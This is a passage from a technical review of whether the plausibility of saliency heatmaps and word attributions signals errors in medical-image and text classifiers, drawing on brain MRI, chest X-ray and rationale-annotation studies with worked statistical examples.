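Testing within predicted grades also leaves the tumour's true grade as a possible confounder. There are only two grades, so every tumour that the model wrongly calls high-grade is lower-grade. Heatmaps on lower-grade tumours generally score lower, perhaps because of the tumours' size or shape, and this alone could make the heatmaps for wrong "high-grade" predictions look less plausible. Among "lower-grade" predictions, the effect would be reversed, because the wrong ones are high-grade tumours, whose heatmaps should score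 higher. The results are what one would expect if this difference between grades were the main cause.

The Occlusion score could still help a doctor, who does not know the true grade. A poor heatmap beside the answer "high-grade" would be a hint that the tumour is lower-grade. But the doctor might get that hint more easily from the scan itself, and a good heatmap beside the answer "lower-grade" would give false reassurance.

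### Five networks and 74 cases

The five networks made 39 wrong predictions in total, with each misclassifying about eight of the 74 cases. This total overstates the evidence because the networks had the same training data and design, so they probably failed on many of the same difficult cases. The 39 errors could involve as few as eight different tumours.

The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the predictions are independent. If five networks make the same mistake on one unusual tumour, and all five heatmaps miss it, the test counts five pieces of evidence where there is little more than one, so the p-values are too small. With so few distinct errors, the test could also easily fail to detect a moderate difference. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs enough wrong predictions, which are hard to collect with an accurate model and a small test set.

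The conference paper covered more tumours. Jin and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into five parts and train five networks, testing each on a different part. In the usual form of this design, every case is tested once. Since 74 cases were 20% of the collection, this gives about 370 predictions, almost the same number as in the journal paper, but each on a different tumour. With an average accuracy of 87.8%, about 45 of them would have been wrong.

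In this version, 12 of the 16 methods showed a significant difference between right and wrong predictions. The greater variety of errors probably explains part of the increase from six. There are other possible reasons:

- The conference paper calculated the importance of each scan by blanking out only the tumour region, while the journal paper blanked out the whole scan.
- The five networks in the conference paper had different training data, and their accuracies varied more. If a less accurate network also had less plausible heatmaps, pooling its predictions with the others' would make wrong predictions score lower overall, even if plausibility did not separate right from wrong within any network.
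- The conference paper compared all right predictions with all wrong ones, without separating the two grades, so the difference between grades may have contributed to its results.

Grad-CAM shows that a statistically significant result can be of little practical use. In the conference paper, its p-value was below 0.001, among the strongest of all the methods, but its average MSFI was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. No doctor could use differences that small. In the journal paper, its medians for right and wrong predictions were both 0.04. Both papers reached the same practical conclusion, because the scores of right and wrong predictions also overlapped in the conference paper.

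### The knee task

On the knee task, none of the 12 methods gave significantly higher scores to correct predictions. For every method, the median score for wrong predictions was equal to or up to 0.02 higher than the median for correct ones. Scores had a slight negative correlation with the model's probability, between −0.16 and −0.03. About 30% of the predictions were wrong, so a shortage of errors cannot explain this result.

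Overall scores were also low, with median MSFI between 0.15 and 0.25, compared with up to 0.83 on the brain task. Most of the heatmaps' weight therefore fell outside the boxes, whether or not the answer was right.

Even a better heatmap might not have exposed the errors. The network has to use the meniscus both to find a tear and to rule one out, so a heatmap that highlights the meniscus is consistent with either answer. The same is true of the tumour in the brain task. A network can use the right region and still misclassify it. The neurosurgeons who tried the brain classifier for Jin and colleagues found the highlighted areas puzzling even when they agreed with them, because a heatmap marks a location without describing what is abnormal about it. MSFI measures only location, so it cannot show whether the network misinterpreted what was there.

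### Whether more faithful heatmaps would do better

Jin and colleagues consider a heatmap's plausibility informative only if the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect its plausibility to predict the model's errors. They therefore consider the test less meaningful for unfaithful methods and report those results only for reference.

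They measured faithfulness by removing parts of each scan, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and recording how quickly the model's performance fell. They then repeated this with randomly shuffled heatmaps. The score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves, so 0 means that the heatmap did no better than a random one. Every method scored close to 0 on the knee task, so the reply is convincing for that task, where the results provide almost no evidence about faithful heatmaps.

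It is less convincing for the brain task. The five most faithful methods by this measure were Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, LIME, Shapley Value Sampling and SmoothGrad, all with scores around 0.5. None of them had significantly higher plausibility scores for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. Occlusion, whose plausibility scores best separated correct from incorrect predictions, had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. Among these methods, the more faithful ones did not have more informative plausibility scores.

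Removing parts of a scan produces unnatural images and wrongly treats neighbouring pixels as independent. The researchers also built a test with artificial tumours, round for one grade and irregular for the other, so that they knew what the model should rely on. The tumour's shape on T1C always matched the label, while its shape on FLAIR matched 70% of the time. The trained network was right 99% of the time when only T1C had the correct shape, and never right when only FLAIR did. A faithful heatmap should therefore have highlighted the tumour on T1C. Guided Backpropagation did best, with an average MSFI of 0.49, and Occlusion scored 0.22.

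None of the 16 methods was reliably faithful, so the experiments don't show what a fully faithful heatmap would achieve. But even a faithful heatmap would not expose every error. If something in a lower-grade tumour leads the network to call it high-grade, the heatmap will highlight that part of the tumour and look plausible, as in the striped fly example.

It is also hard to predict which method will be faithful. Jin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the faithfulness rankings on their two tasks. On their artificial tumours, SmoothGrad scored 0.03 and Input×Gradient scored 0.23. Input×Gradient is equivalent to a method called LRP in some networks. Yet *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a newer benchmark on brain MRI, found that SmoothGrad was better than LRP at placing a heatmap's weight on the relevant brain region.

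Plausibility cannot replace such tests. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) compared 13 methods on 20 metrics. One method had an average rank of 4.7 for plausibility but 8.4 for faithfulness, while two others ranked well on both. Like the MRI benchmark, this study ranks explanation methods, not predictions.

### Neurosurgeons' ratings

A doctor might notice something in a heatmap that MSFI misses. For the conference paper, six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgment. Their average ratings correlated at 0.43 with MSFI, 0.43 with the ordinary feature portion and 0.26 with IoU. In the journal paper, average ratings from 30 neurosurgeons correlated at 0.59 with MSFI, so MSFI accounted for about 35% of the variation in those ratings. Weighting the scans did not bring MSFI much closer to the doctors' ratings than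 the ordinary feature portion in either paper.

Agreement among the doctors was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.16 in the conference paper and 0.528 in the journal paper, both below the minimum of 0.667 that researchers usually want. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was −0.017 and 0.009. Kappa normally treats any two different ratings as a complete disagreement, even 7 and 8 out of 10, which may be why it stayed near zero while alpha rose.

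For some methods, the ratings differed widely from the MSFI scores. In the conference paper, SmoothGrad received the highest average rating, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its MSFI was only 0.27. Input×Gradient had an MSFI of 0.51 but a rating of 0.1. Jin and colleagues selected only two cases for the survey, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, so the ratings are based on very little evidence.

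A good neurosurgeon may be able to spot errors from heatmaps when MSFI cannot. The low agreement between doctors makes this less likely for neurosurgeons in general, because if two doctors judge the same heatmap differently, at least one will often draw the wrong conclusion. The same group later studied how 35 neurosurgeons use such heatmaps in practice.

### Misleading explanations and average plausibility

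*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* used the 370 brain predictions from the journal paper to test whether methods with higher average plausibility give more misleading explanations. It counts an explanation as misleading if its plausibility minus the probability the model gave the true label is above a set threshold. Across the 16 methods, average plausibility had a high Spearman correlation with the percentage of misleading explanations.

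Much of this correlation follows from the definition. All 16 methods explain the same predictions, so the probability of the true label is the same for each and only plausibility varies. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model gives the true grade a probability of 0.2. A method that scores every heatmap at 0.8 produces a misleading explanation, because its score exceeds the probability by 0.6, while a method that scores every heatmap at 0.4 does not, because the difference is only 0.2. Neither method's scores contain any information about errors, since they are the same for every heatmap. Grad-CAM, whose median score is 0.04, could hardly ever produce a misleading explanation.

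The correlation is not completely inevitable, because a method can have high average plausibility and no misleading explanations. Suppose a model makes 90 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, and gives the true grade a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. One method's heatmaps have a plausibility of 0.9 for right predictions and 0.1 for wrong ones. Its average is 0.82, and none of its explanations are misleading. Another method's heatmaps all have a plausibility of 0.8. Its average is slightly lower, but all 10 of its explanations for wrong predictions are misleading. A high correlation therefore suggests, as the Mann–Whitney tests did, that few of the 16 methods separated right from wrong predictions well enough to break the link between average plausibility and misleading explanations.

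A fairer test would shuffle each method's plausibility scores among the 370 predictions. Shuffling keeps the method's average but removes any connection between plausibility and correctness. If the correlation were just as high after shuffling, it would be due to the averages alone.

Another limitation Jin, Li and Hamarneh raise is that the 16 methods differ in faithfulness. They looked separately at the five more faithful methods and saw the same tendency, but five methods were too few for a statistical test. The tendency is unsurprising because their count of misleading explanations depends on plausibility and the model's probabilities, not on faithfulness.

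Their practical warning holds even if the correlation is mostly a result of arithmetic. A developer who chose a method by average plausibility would prefer DeepLift or Guided Grad-CAM to Occlusion, the only method whose scores differed greatly between right and wrong predictions. Half of the wrong predictions had heatmaps that scored 0.80 or more with Guided Grad-CAM, while half scored 0.24 or less with Occlusion.

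A method chosen for its plausible heatmaps on one task might not produce plausible heatmaps on another. Across the 12 methods tested on both tasks, the journal paper's median plausibility scores for correct predictions had only a moderate correlation between brain and knee scans, of about 0.5. Feature Ablation ranked fifth on brain tumours but close to the bottom on knees, while SmoothGrad rose from third-lowest on brain tumours to near the top on knees. Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest that task difficulty and model accuracy may affect plausibility, since scores were significantly lower on the knee task, where the networks made more errors. However, two tasks that also differed in their annotations and network design are not enough to separate these possible causes.

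## Heatmaps and model confidence in chest X-rays

On the brain scans, plausible heatmaps were more reliably associated with confident predictions than with correct ones. Chest X-rays allow a larger test of the link with confidence. Stanford University's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) publishes CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. These include an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), air around the lungs (pneumothorax) and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

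CheXlocalize scored seven heatmap methods against outlines drawn by two radiologists: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. The classifiers were convolutional networks with mid-2010s designs that gave a separate probability for each finding. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so that human experts could be scored against the same reference.

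Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than the second group of radiologists'. Its hit rate in the pointing game, which checks only the heatmap's highest point, was 29.4% lower. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. The radiologists also differed from the reference, and their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

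### The strength of the link

The team then compared Grad-CAM's IoU with the probability the model gave the finding. The relationship was positive for all ten findings. Across 2,365 cases, each one finding on one X-ray, the Spearman correlation was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.248 to 0.322), which is within the range found on the brain scans.

A correlation this size is little help in judging a single X-ray. Its square is 0.08, so the ranking by overlap accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by probability. If both quantities followed bell curves, a heatmap with above-median overlap would come with an above-median probability about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Measuring the overlap also requires a radiologist's outline, which a doctor using the model would not have.

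Pneumothorax had the highest correlation, 0.734, but it was based on only 11 cases. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9. The highest of ten estimates is also likely to be too high, especially if it comes from the smallest sample. The correlation of 0.690 for pleural effusion is better supported (p < 0.001).

### Where the correlation comes from

Part of the correlation may come from how the team scored the model's errors. They included false positives, where the model predicts a finding that is absent, and false negatives, where it misses one that is present. A false positive has no outline for the heatmap to overlap, so its IoU is always 0. For false negatives, the team erased the heatmap if the model's probability was below a cut-off, which also makes the IoU 0.

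Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 to four X-rays that show pleural effusion, and each heatmap has an IoU of 0.4. It wrongly reports effusion in two X-rays, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and misses it in two others, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The heatmaps for these four errors have an IoU of 0. The Spearman correlation between probability and IoU is 0.87 over all eight X-rays, even though IoU doesn't vary with probability among the four correct detections.

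Confident false positives would have the opposite effect, because they combine a high probability with zero overlap. The team does not separate these effects, so how much of the 0.285 they explain is unknown. A second analysis avoids the zeros by using only X-rays that show the finding and counting hits and misses instead of IoU. Higher probabilities went with more hits for only four of the ten findings. A hit or miss carries less information than an IoU, so this analysis could have failed to detect weaker associations.

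The size of the finding alone could also explain the correlation, if the model is more confident about large findings. Among correct detections, the predicted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest example of a finding. The team tested size and probability only in separate regressions, so they did not rule this out. Hit rates have the same problem, since a large outline is easier to hit.

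### Confidence without calibration

The team used the probability of the finding as the model's confidence, but the two differ when the model answers "no". If the model gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.05, it is 95% confident that there is no pneumothorax. If the patient does have one, the model is confidently wrong, but the analysis counts this as a low-confidence case with a poor heatmap.

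Even with a better measure of confidence, a correlation would not show whether that confidence is justified. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) measures a chest X-ray model's confidence by how far a probability is from 0.5, and plots a separate calibration curve to assess whether that confidence is justified.

Suppose a well-calibrated model makes 100 positive predictions at each of four levels of confidence:

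| Confidence | Right predictions | Average IoU | Confidence after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 0.5 | 99% |

Inflating the probabilities as in the last column, without changing the predictions or heatmaps, keeps the cases in the same order, so the Spearman correlation between confidence and IoU does not change. But the model is now badly calibrated, because 40 of its 100 predictions at 96% confidence are wrong.

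A model's probabilities can also shift when it moves to a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on X-rays from Stanford. The model still ranked patients fairly well by their risk of oedema (fluid in the lungs), but its probabilities were so low that it detected only one of 121 cases at the cut-off chosen at the NIH. A rank correlation cannot detect this kind of shift, because probabilities can fall without changing the order of the patients.

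### Confident errors in the right place

An IoU of 0 for every false positive hides how convincing its heatmap may look to a doctor. Chapagai and colleagues avoided this by using a score that needs no outline of the disease. They located the chest region on each X-ray and calculated the heatmap's "anatomical enrichment":

*E* = (feature portion for the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

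A uniform heatmap has an *E* of 1. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's weight, *E* is 1.6. The researchers tested the DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive predictions were wrong.

The table shows how well Grad-CAM's enrichment alone separates correct from incorrect positive predictions, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. It also shows how adding enrichment changed the AUROC of an error detector that the researchers had fitted at the NIH using the model's confidence.

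| Test site | DenseNet-121, enrichment alone | DenseNet-121, change when added | ViT-B/16, enrichment alone | ViT-B/16, change when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. Enrichment was clearly informative only for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and there it made the combined detector worse. At the NIH, predictions with more plausible heatmaps were wrong slightly more often than others with similar confidence, so the detector learned to treat plausibility as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed.

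Much of this reversal probably reflects which findings the model reported at each hospital. Within single findings, the median AUROC of the DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so much of the apparent signal in Hanoi seems to come from differences between findings, as in the earlier example of classes A and B.

For positive predictions, enrichment and confidence were also nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. The construction of the DenseNet-121 helps to explain this. Its last step averages the evidence for a finding over a grid of image regions. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map, up to a constant factor, satisfies

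Σ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*)

Here *M*(*u*, *v*) is the value of one grid cell, *HW* is the number of cells, *z* is the model's score for the finding and *b* is a constant. If four cells have the values 6, 2, 1 and −1, their total is 8 and *z* − *b* is their average, 2. Swapping the 6 with any other value leaves the score unchanged. Confidence depends on the total evidence, so moving the evidence can change how plausible the heatmap is without changing the model's confidence. A confident false positive needs strong evidence, which Chapagai and colleagues note usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

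Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility because a heatmap on the wrong lung scores as well as one on the correct lung, a difference a radiologist might notice. Chapagai and colleagues also found some evidence of a link between detecting a finding and locating it. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121's heatmaps hit the radiologists' outline for 68.7% of the findings it detected, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings. The transformer's heatmaps showed the reverse pattern, hitting the outline for 15.1% of detected findings and 36.8% of all outlined findings, but Grad-CAM explains transformers poorly.

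### Accurate models with implausible heatmaps

In the CheXlocalize tests, the model detected support devices accurately, but its heatmaps for them had low plausibility. Its AUROC was 0.969, meaning that an X-ray with a device almost always received a higher probability than one without. But the heatmaps' average IoU was only 0.163, and their hit rate was 35.5%, compared with more than 90% for the second group of radiologists.

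Some of this gap comes from Grad-CAM's low resolution. It computes a 14 × 14 grid and stretches it over an X-ray usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is far wider than a tube. If a tube covers 2% of the image and the highlighted area covers 12% and includes the whole tube, the IoU is 0.17. The low overlap therefore does not show whether the model used the devices or something that tends to appear with them.

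A model with a more transparent design avoids part of this problem. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divides each X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately with a network, and averages the scores. A map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The model's AUROC was 0.907, almost the same as the 0.908 of a conventional network with the same core design. On CheXlocalize, MedicalPatchNet's heatmaps had a hit rate of 48.5%, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the conventional network.

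The two models were equally accurate, so the difference in plausibility did not reflect a difference in accuracy. It may come from the explanation methods, from what the models learned, or both. The patch map gives each patch's exact contribution, so its misses are harder to attribute to an unfaithful heatmap, but it cannot show what the network used within a patch.

Plausibility can also change when researchers retrain the same model. Du, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, trained small networks on chest X-rays five times, changing only the random starting weights. Both accuracy and IoU varied substantially between runs. The test set had only 91 X-rays, so three more errors would lower accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Even so, if two models are each trained only once, a difference in their plausibility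 could easily be due to chance.

### Training models to look in the right place

If implausible heatmaps were a reliable sign of a poor model, training methods that improved either the heatmaps or the model should improve both. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), using ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They planted shortcuts in the training data and reversed them in the test data, so that a model relying on a shortcut would do badly.

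The first experiment used artificial images in which the network had to tell one cross from two. During training, the corner in which a small box appeared indicated the correct answer. During testing, the same corner indicated the opposite answer, and an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0. Methods that discouraged the network from using anything outside the crosses improved both its performance and its heatmaps, and performance and heatmap quality were strongly related across training runs.

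The researchers then used real X-rays for two tasks:

- **Hospital task:** The network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one X-ray collection and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these shares. The target region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where earlier models had relied on the patient's shoulder.
- **View task:** The network had to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the positive cases came from one view, either front-to-back or back-to-front, and in testing they came mostly from the other. The target regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

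Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. "Masked" training shuffled the pixels outside the target region. ActDiff showed the network both the original image and the shuffled version, and penalized differences between its internal representations of the two:

loss = classification loss + λ‖*o*(*x*ₘₐₛₖₑ𝒹) − *o*(*x*)‖₂

Here *o* is the network's internal representation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adversarial method had the same goal, but it trained a second network to tell the two representations apart and the classifier to make them hard to distinguish. GradMask and RRR directly penalized the influence of pixels outside the region. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with IoU calculated from Integrated Gradients heatmaps.

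| Training method | Hospital task, AUROC | Hospital task, IoU | View task, AUROC | View task, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On the hospital task, masked training gave the best AUROC but only a small gain in IoU, and its IoU fell slightly when the researchers used Occlusion heatmaps instead. When the hospital task had no planted shortcut, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.42 to 0.48 but the AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

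The results do not rule out a relationship. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUROC and IoU on the hospital task. Across the six training methods, the Spearman correlation between AUROC and IoU is 0.67 for that task and −0.31 for the view task, but six methods are too few to give either number much weight. Viviano and colleagues also plotted the individual training runs and did not find the positive relationship in the real X-rays that they found in the artificial images.

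One likely reason is that a shortcut can lie inside the target region. The direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, so a network can detect the view from the lungs. The target circle in the hospital task also covered much more than the heart. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets and extreme shifts. They compared whole models, so their experiment does not test whether a model's individual errors have less plausible heatmaps.

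### Human and model uncertainty

Someone who is unsure what an X-ray shows will struggle to say where a heatmap should lie, so their doubt affects how they judge its plausibility. If people and models were unsure about the same images, a person's doubt would be at least a weak sign of the model's uncertainty.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, found only weak agreement between human and model uncertainty on everyday photographs. They used three collections in which several people had labelled each image, and calculated the spread of those labels and of the model's probabilities in the same way. Across six ways of estimating the model's uncertainty, the highest correlations with human uncertainty were 0.24, 0.005 and 0.35 respectively. Training the models on the spread of human labels instead of a single correct answer produced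 correlations of 0.34, 0.09 and 0.47.

Model uncertainty can agree better with expert uncertainty in medicine. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) describes a reasonably well-calibrated pathology model that was more uncertain about cases where pathologists disagreed more.

Radiologists often disagree about chest X-rays too. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examined the labels that five radiologists gave to 500 cases from the Stanford test set. All five agreed that atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue, was present in 32 cases and absent in 200. The radiologists disagreed on the other 268, so a prediction that counts as wrong may match some experts' opinion.

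Readers' stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether they agree with another expert. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays, readers expressed confidence but disagreed with the original radiology report in 23.0% of readings, and expressed uncertainty but agreed with it in 22.7%. They hedged in 84.1% of readings of poor-quality X-rays, compared with 44.2% for good ones.

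## Highlighted words in text classifiers

Annotators can mark their reasons more directly in text than on an X-ray, because they can highlight the words that led them to a label, whereas an outline on an X-ray shows only where a finding is. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked people to judge the sentiment of short reviews and mark every word that supported their choice. For common-sense questions, they told people to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. In most earlier datasets, annotators received the label and then looked for words that justified it.

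Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used a collection called e-SNLI, in which a classifier has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In this pair, the words in bold are an annotator's reasons for the label "contradiction":

- An adult dressed in black **holds a stick**.
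- An adult is walking away, **empty-handed**.

Suppose an attribution method ranks "stick" highest of the 14 words, followed by "empty-handed", "walking", "holds", "black", "away", "dressed" and "a". Atanasova and colleagues score the ranking by average precision, a form of AUPRC. For each word the annotator marked, they calculate the share of marked words among those ranked at or above it, and then average these shares.

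| Marked word | Rank | Marked words so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| stick | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| empty-handed | 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| holds | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| a | 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.81, while random orders of these 14 words would average 0.41. It would rise to 0.92 if the annotator had not marked "a", which is hardly evidence but stands between "holds" and "stick". *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, adds that token F1 and IoU give no credit for a different word with the same meaning.

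Explanations of wrong answers are harder to score in text than in the brain scans, because the words people highlight depend on the label they have in mind. Someone who considers a mixed review positive will mark different words from someone who considers it negative. As in the original pointing game, Atanasova and colleagues computed attributions for the true label even when the classifier had chosen another. Like most experiments on highlighted words, theirs compares averages between models and explanation methods. It does not test whether a model's highlights are less plausible when its answer is wrong.

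### Accuracy and agreement across models

If plausible highlights were a sign of an accurate model, better classifiers' highlights would agree more closely with annotators'. Atanasova and colleagues trained an early transformer language model (BERT) and two older kinds of network, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The table compares each network's classification performance (F1, averaged over the classes) with the average precision of its plain gradients, one of the simplest attribution methods.

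| Dataset | BERT, F1 | BERT, agreement | CNN, F1 | CNN, agreement | LSTM, F1 | LSTM, agreement | Random order, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.892 | 0.614 | 0.768 | 0.600 | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 0.856 | 0.187 | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.567 | 0.108 | 0.079 |
| Tweets | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.573 |

The models' rankings by classification performance and by agreement with the annotators match only for film reviews. On sentence pairs, the LSTM classified better than the CNN but agreed less with the annotators. On tweets, the CNN had the highest agreement, although BERT was the better classifier. The tweet result contradicts the statement by Atanasova and colleagues that the older networks always agreed less than BERT, which they take as a sign that performance and agreement are correlated.

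Some of the agreement exists without training. On sentence pairs, an LSTM with random weights had an agreement score of 0.411, well above the 0.297 for a random order. On film reviews, training raised the LSTM's F1 from 0.363 to 0.567 but its agreement only from 0.106 to 0.108.

Jakobsen and colleagues compared 16 transformer models of different sizes. The larger models generally predicted labels better, but their highlights tended to match people's highlights less well. Size and agreement were negatively correlated in five of six combinations of dataset and attribution method, and the correlation was statistically significant in four of these. In the sixth combination, the correlation was positive and statistically significant.

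*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found that plausibility rose with model size in newer models. Delaunay tested decision models, language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In one task, the models sorted 300 artificial emergency-room notes by urgency. The notes combined neutral filler with planted clinical signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. For 40 notes, Delaunay checked how many of the highest-ranked words were in the sentences with the planted signs, counting only notes that the model had classified correctly.

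| Model | Accuracy, three-way question | Share of top words in planted signs |
|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 49.0% | 0.40 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 62.0% | 0.48 |
| d1-3B | 90.3% | 0.53 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 97.3% | 0.51 |
| Tev1-4B | 98.0% | 0.55 |
| Nimble-9B | 99.7% | 0.58 |

Across these six models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and plausibility is 0.94, much stronger than in the older experiments. The design of the notes may explain the difference. The planted signs determine the correct answer, so a model can hardly be accurate without using them. In a real review, words that no annotator marked can also help predict the sentiment, and a better classifier may use more of them.

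### Training for accuracy and agreement together

A more direct test is to raise a classifier's plausibility deliberately and see what happens to its accuracy. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, did this by adding a second term to the training loss:

loss = *w*₁ × classification loss + *w*₂ × highlight loss, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

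For the highlight loss, the classifier receives only the words that people marked in a text, and then two random selections of words from the same text. If *g* is its score for the correct class, *h* the marked words and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the random selections, then

highlight loss = −ln [*e*^*g*(*h*) / (*e*^*g*(*h*) + *e*^*g*(*r*₁) + *e*^*g*(*r*₂))]

The loss is 1.10 if all three selections receive the same score, and falls to 0.24 if the marked words score 2 and both random selections score 0. The classifier therefore learns to respond more strongly to the words people marked. The loss doesn't use the attribution method, so the classifier is not simply learning to produce attractive explanations.

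Resck and colleagues varied the two weights to produce a series of classifiers for each dataset. They used two small BERT variants, training only the final layer of each on this combined loss, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF). From each series, they picked one classifier that seemed a good compromise and compared it with one trained the ordinary way. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with plausibility measured by the AUPRC of LIME explanations.

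| Dataset | Classifier | Change in accuracy | Change in plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| Hate speech | TF-IDF | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 |
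| Tweets | TF-IDF | +0.24 | +0.40 |

Most of the changes are small. For DistilBERT on hate speech, many texts already had a perfect plausibility score, and leaving them out raises the plausibility gain from 1.1 to 3.3 points. Accuracy rose slightly in five of the nine cases, but Resck and colleagues chose the compromises between plausibility and accuracy using the test data, which tends to inflate the reported results. The clearest trade-off is for TF-IDF on hate speech, which had both the largest gain in plausibility and the largest loss of accuracy.

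Someone who compared the two TF-IDF hate speech classifiers by their highlights would prefer the one that makes more mistakes. The plausibility scores would not reveal all of these mistakes. The annotators marked no words in ordinary posts, so Resck and colleagues could score explanations only for the hate speech class. When the classifier wrongly calls an ordinary post hateful, there are no annotator highlights to compare with its explanation.

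Classifiers with more plausible explanations might still do better on text unlike their training data, which an ordinary test set cannot show. Resck and colleagues report that their method can improve performance on data from a different source. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports mixed results from training with human highlights, but this training helped its BERT model when the training and test texts came from different domains.

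### Whether attributions reveal confidence

Atanasova and colleagues also tested, without using human highlights, whether attributions show how confident a model is. An attribution method can give a word a separate score for each class. When a model is confident in one class, some words should score high for that class and low for the others, and these differences should be small when the model is unsure. They added up the differences over each text, used logistic regression to estimate the model's confidence from them, and measured the average error of the estimate.

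The table compares this error with agreement for BERT on tweets. BERT was nearly always confident, so these errors come from a version of the test in which the researchers repeated low-confidence examples to balance the data. Gradient methods produce many numbers per word, which the researchers combined by taking their mean or their norm, a measure of overall size.

| Method | Agreement with highlights | Error in estimated confidence |
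|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, norm | 0.774 | 0.252 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.232 |
| Guided Backpropagation, norm | 0.726 | 0.261 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.725 | 0.248 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.716 | 0.169 |
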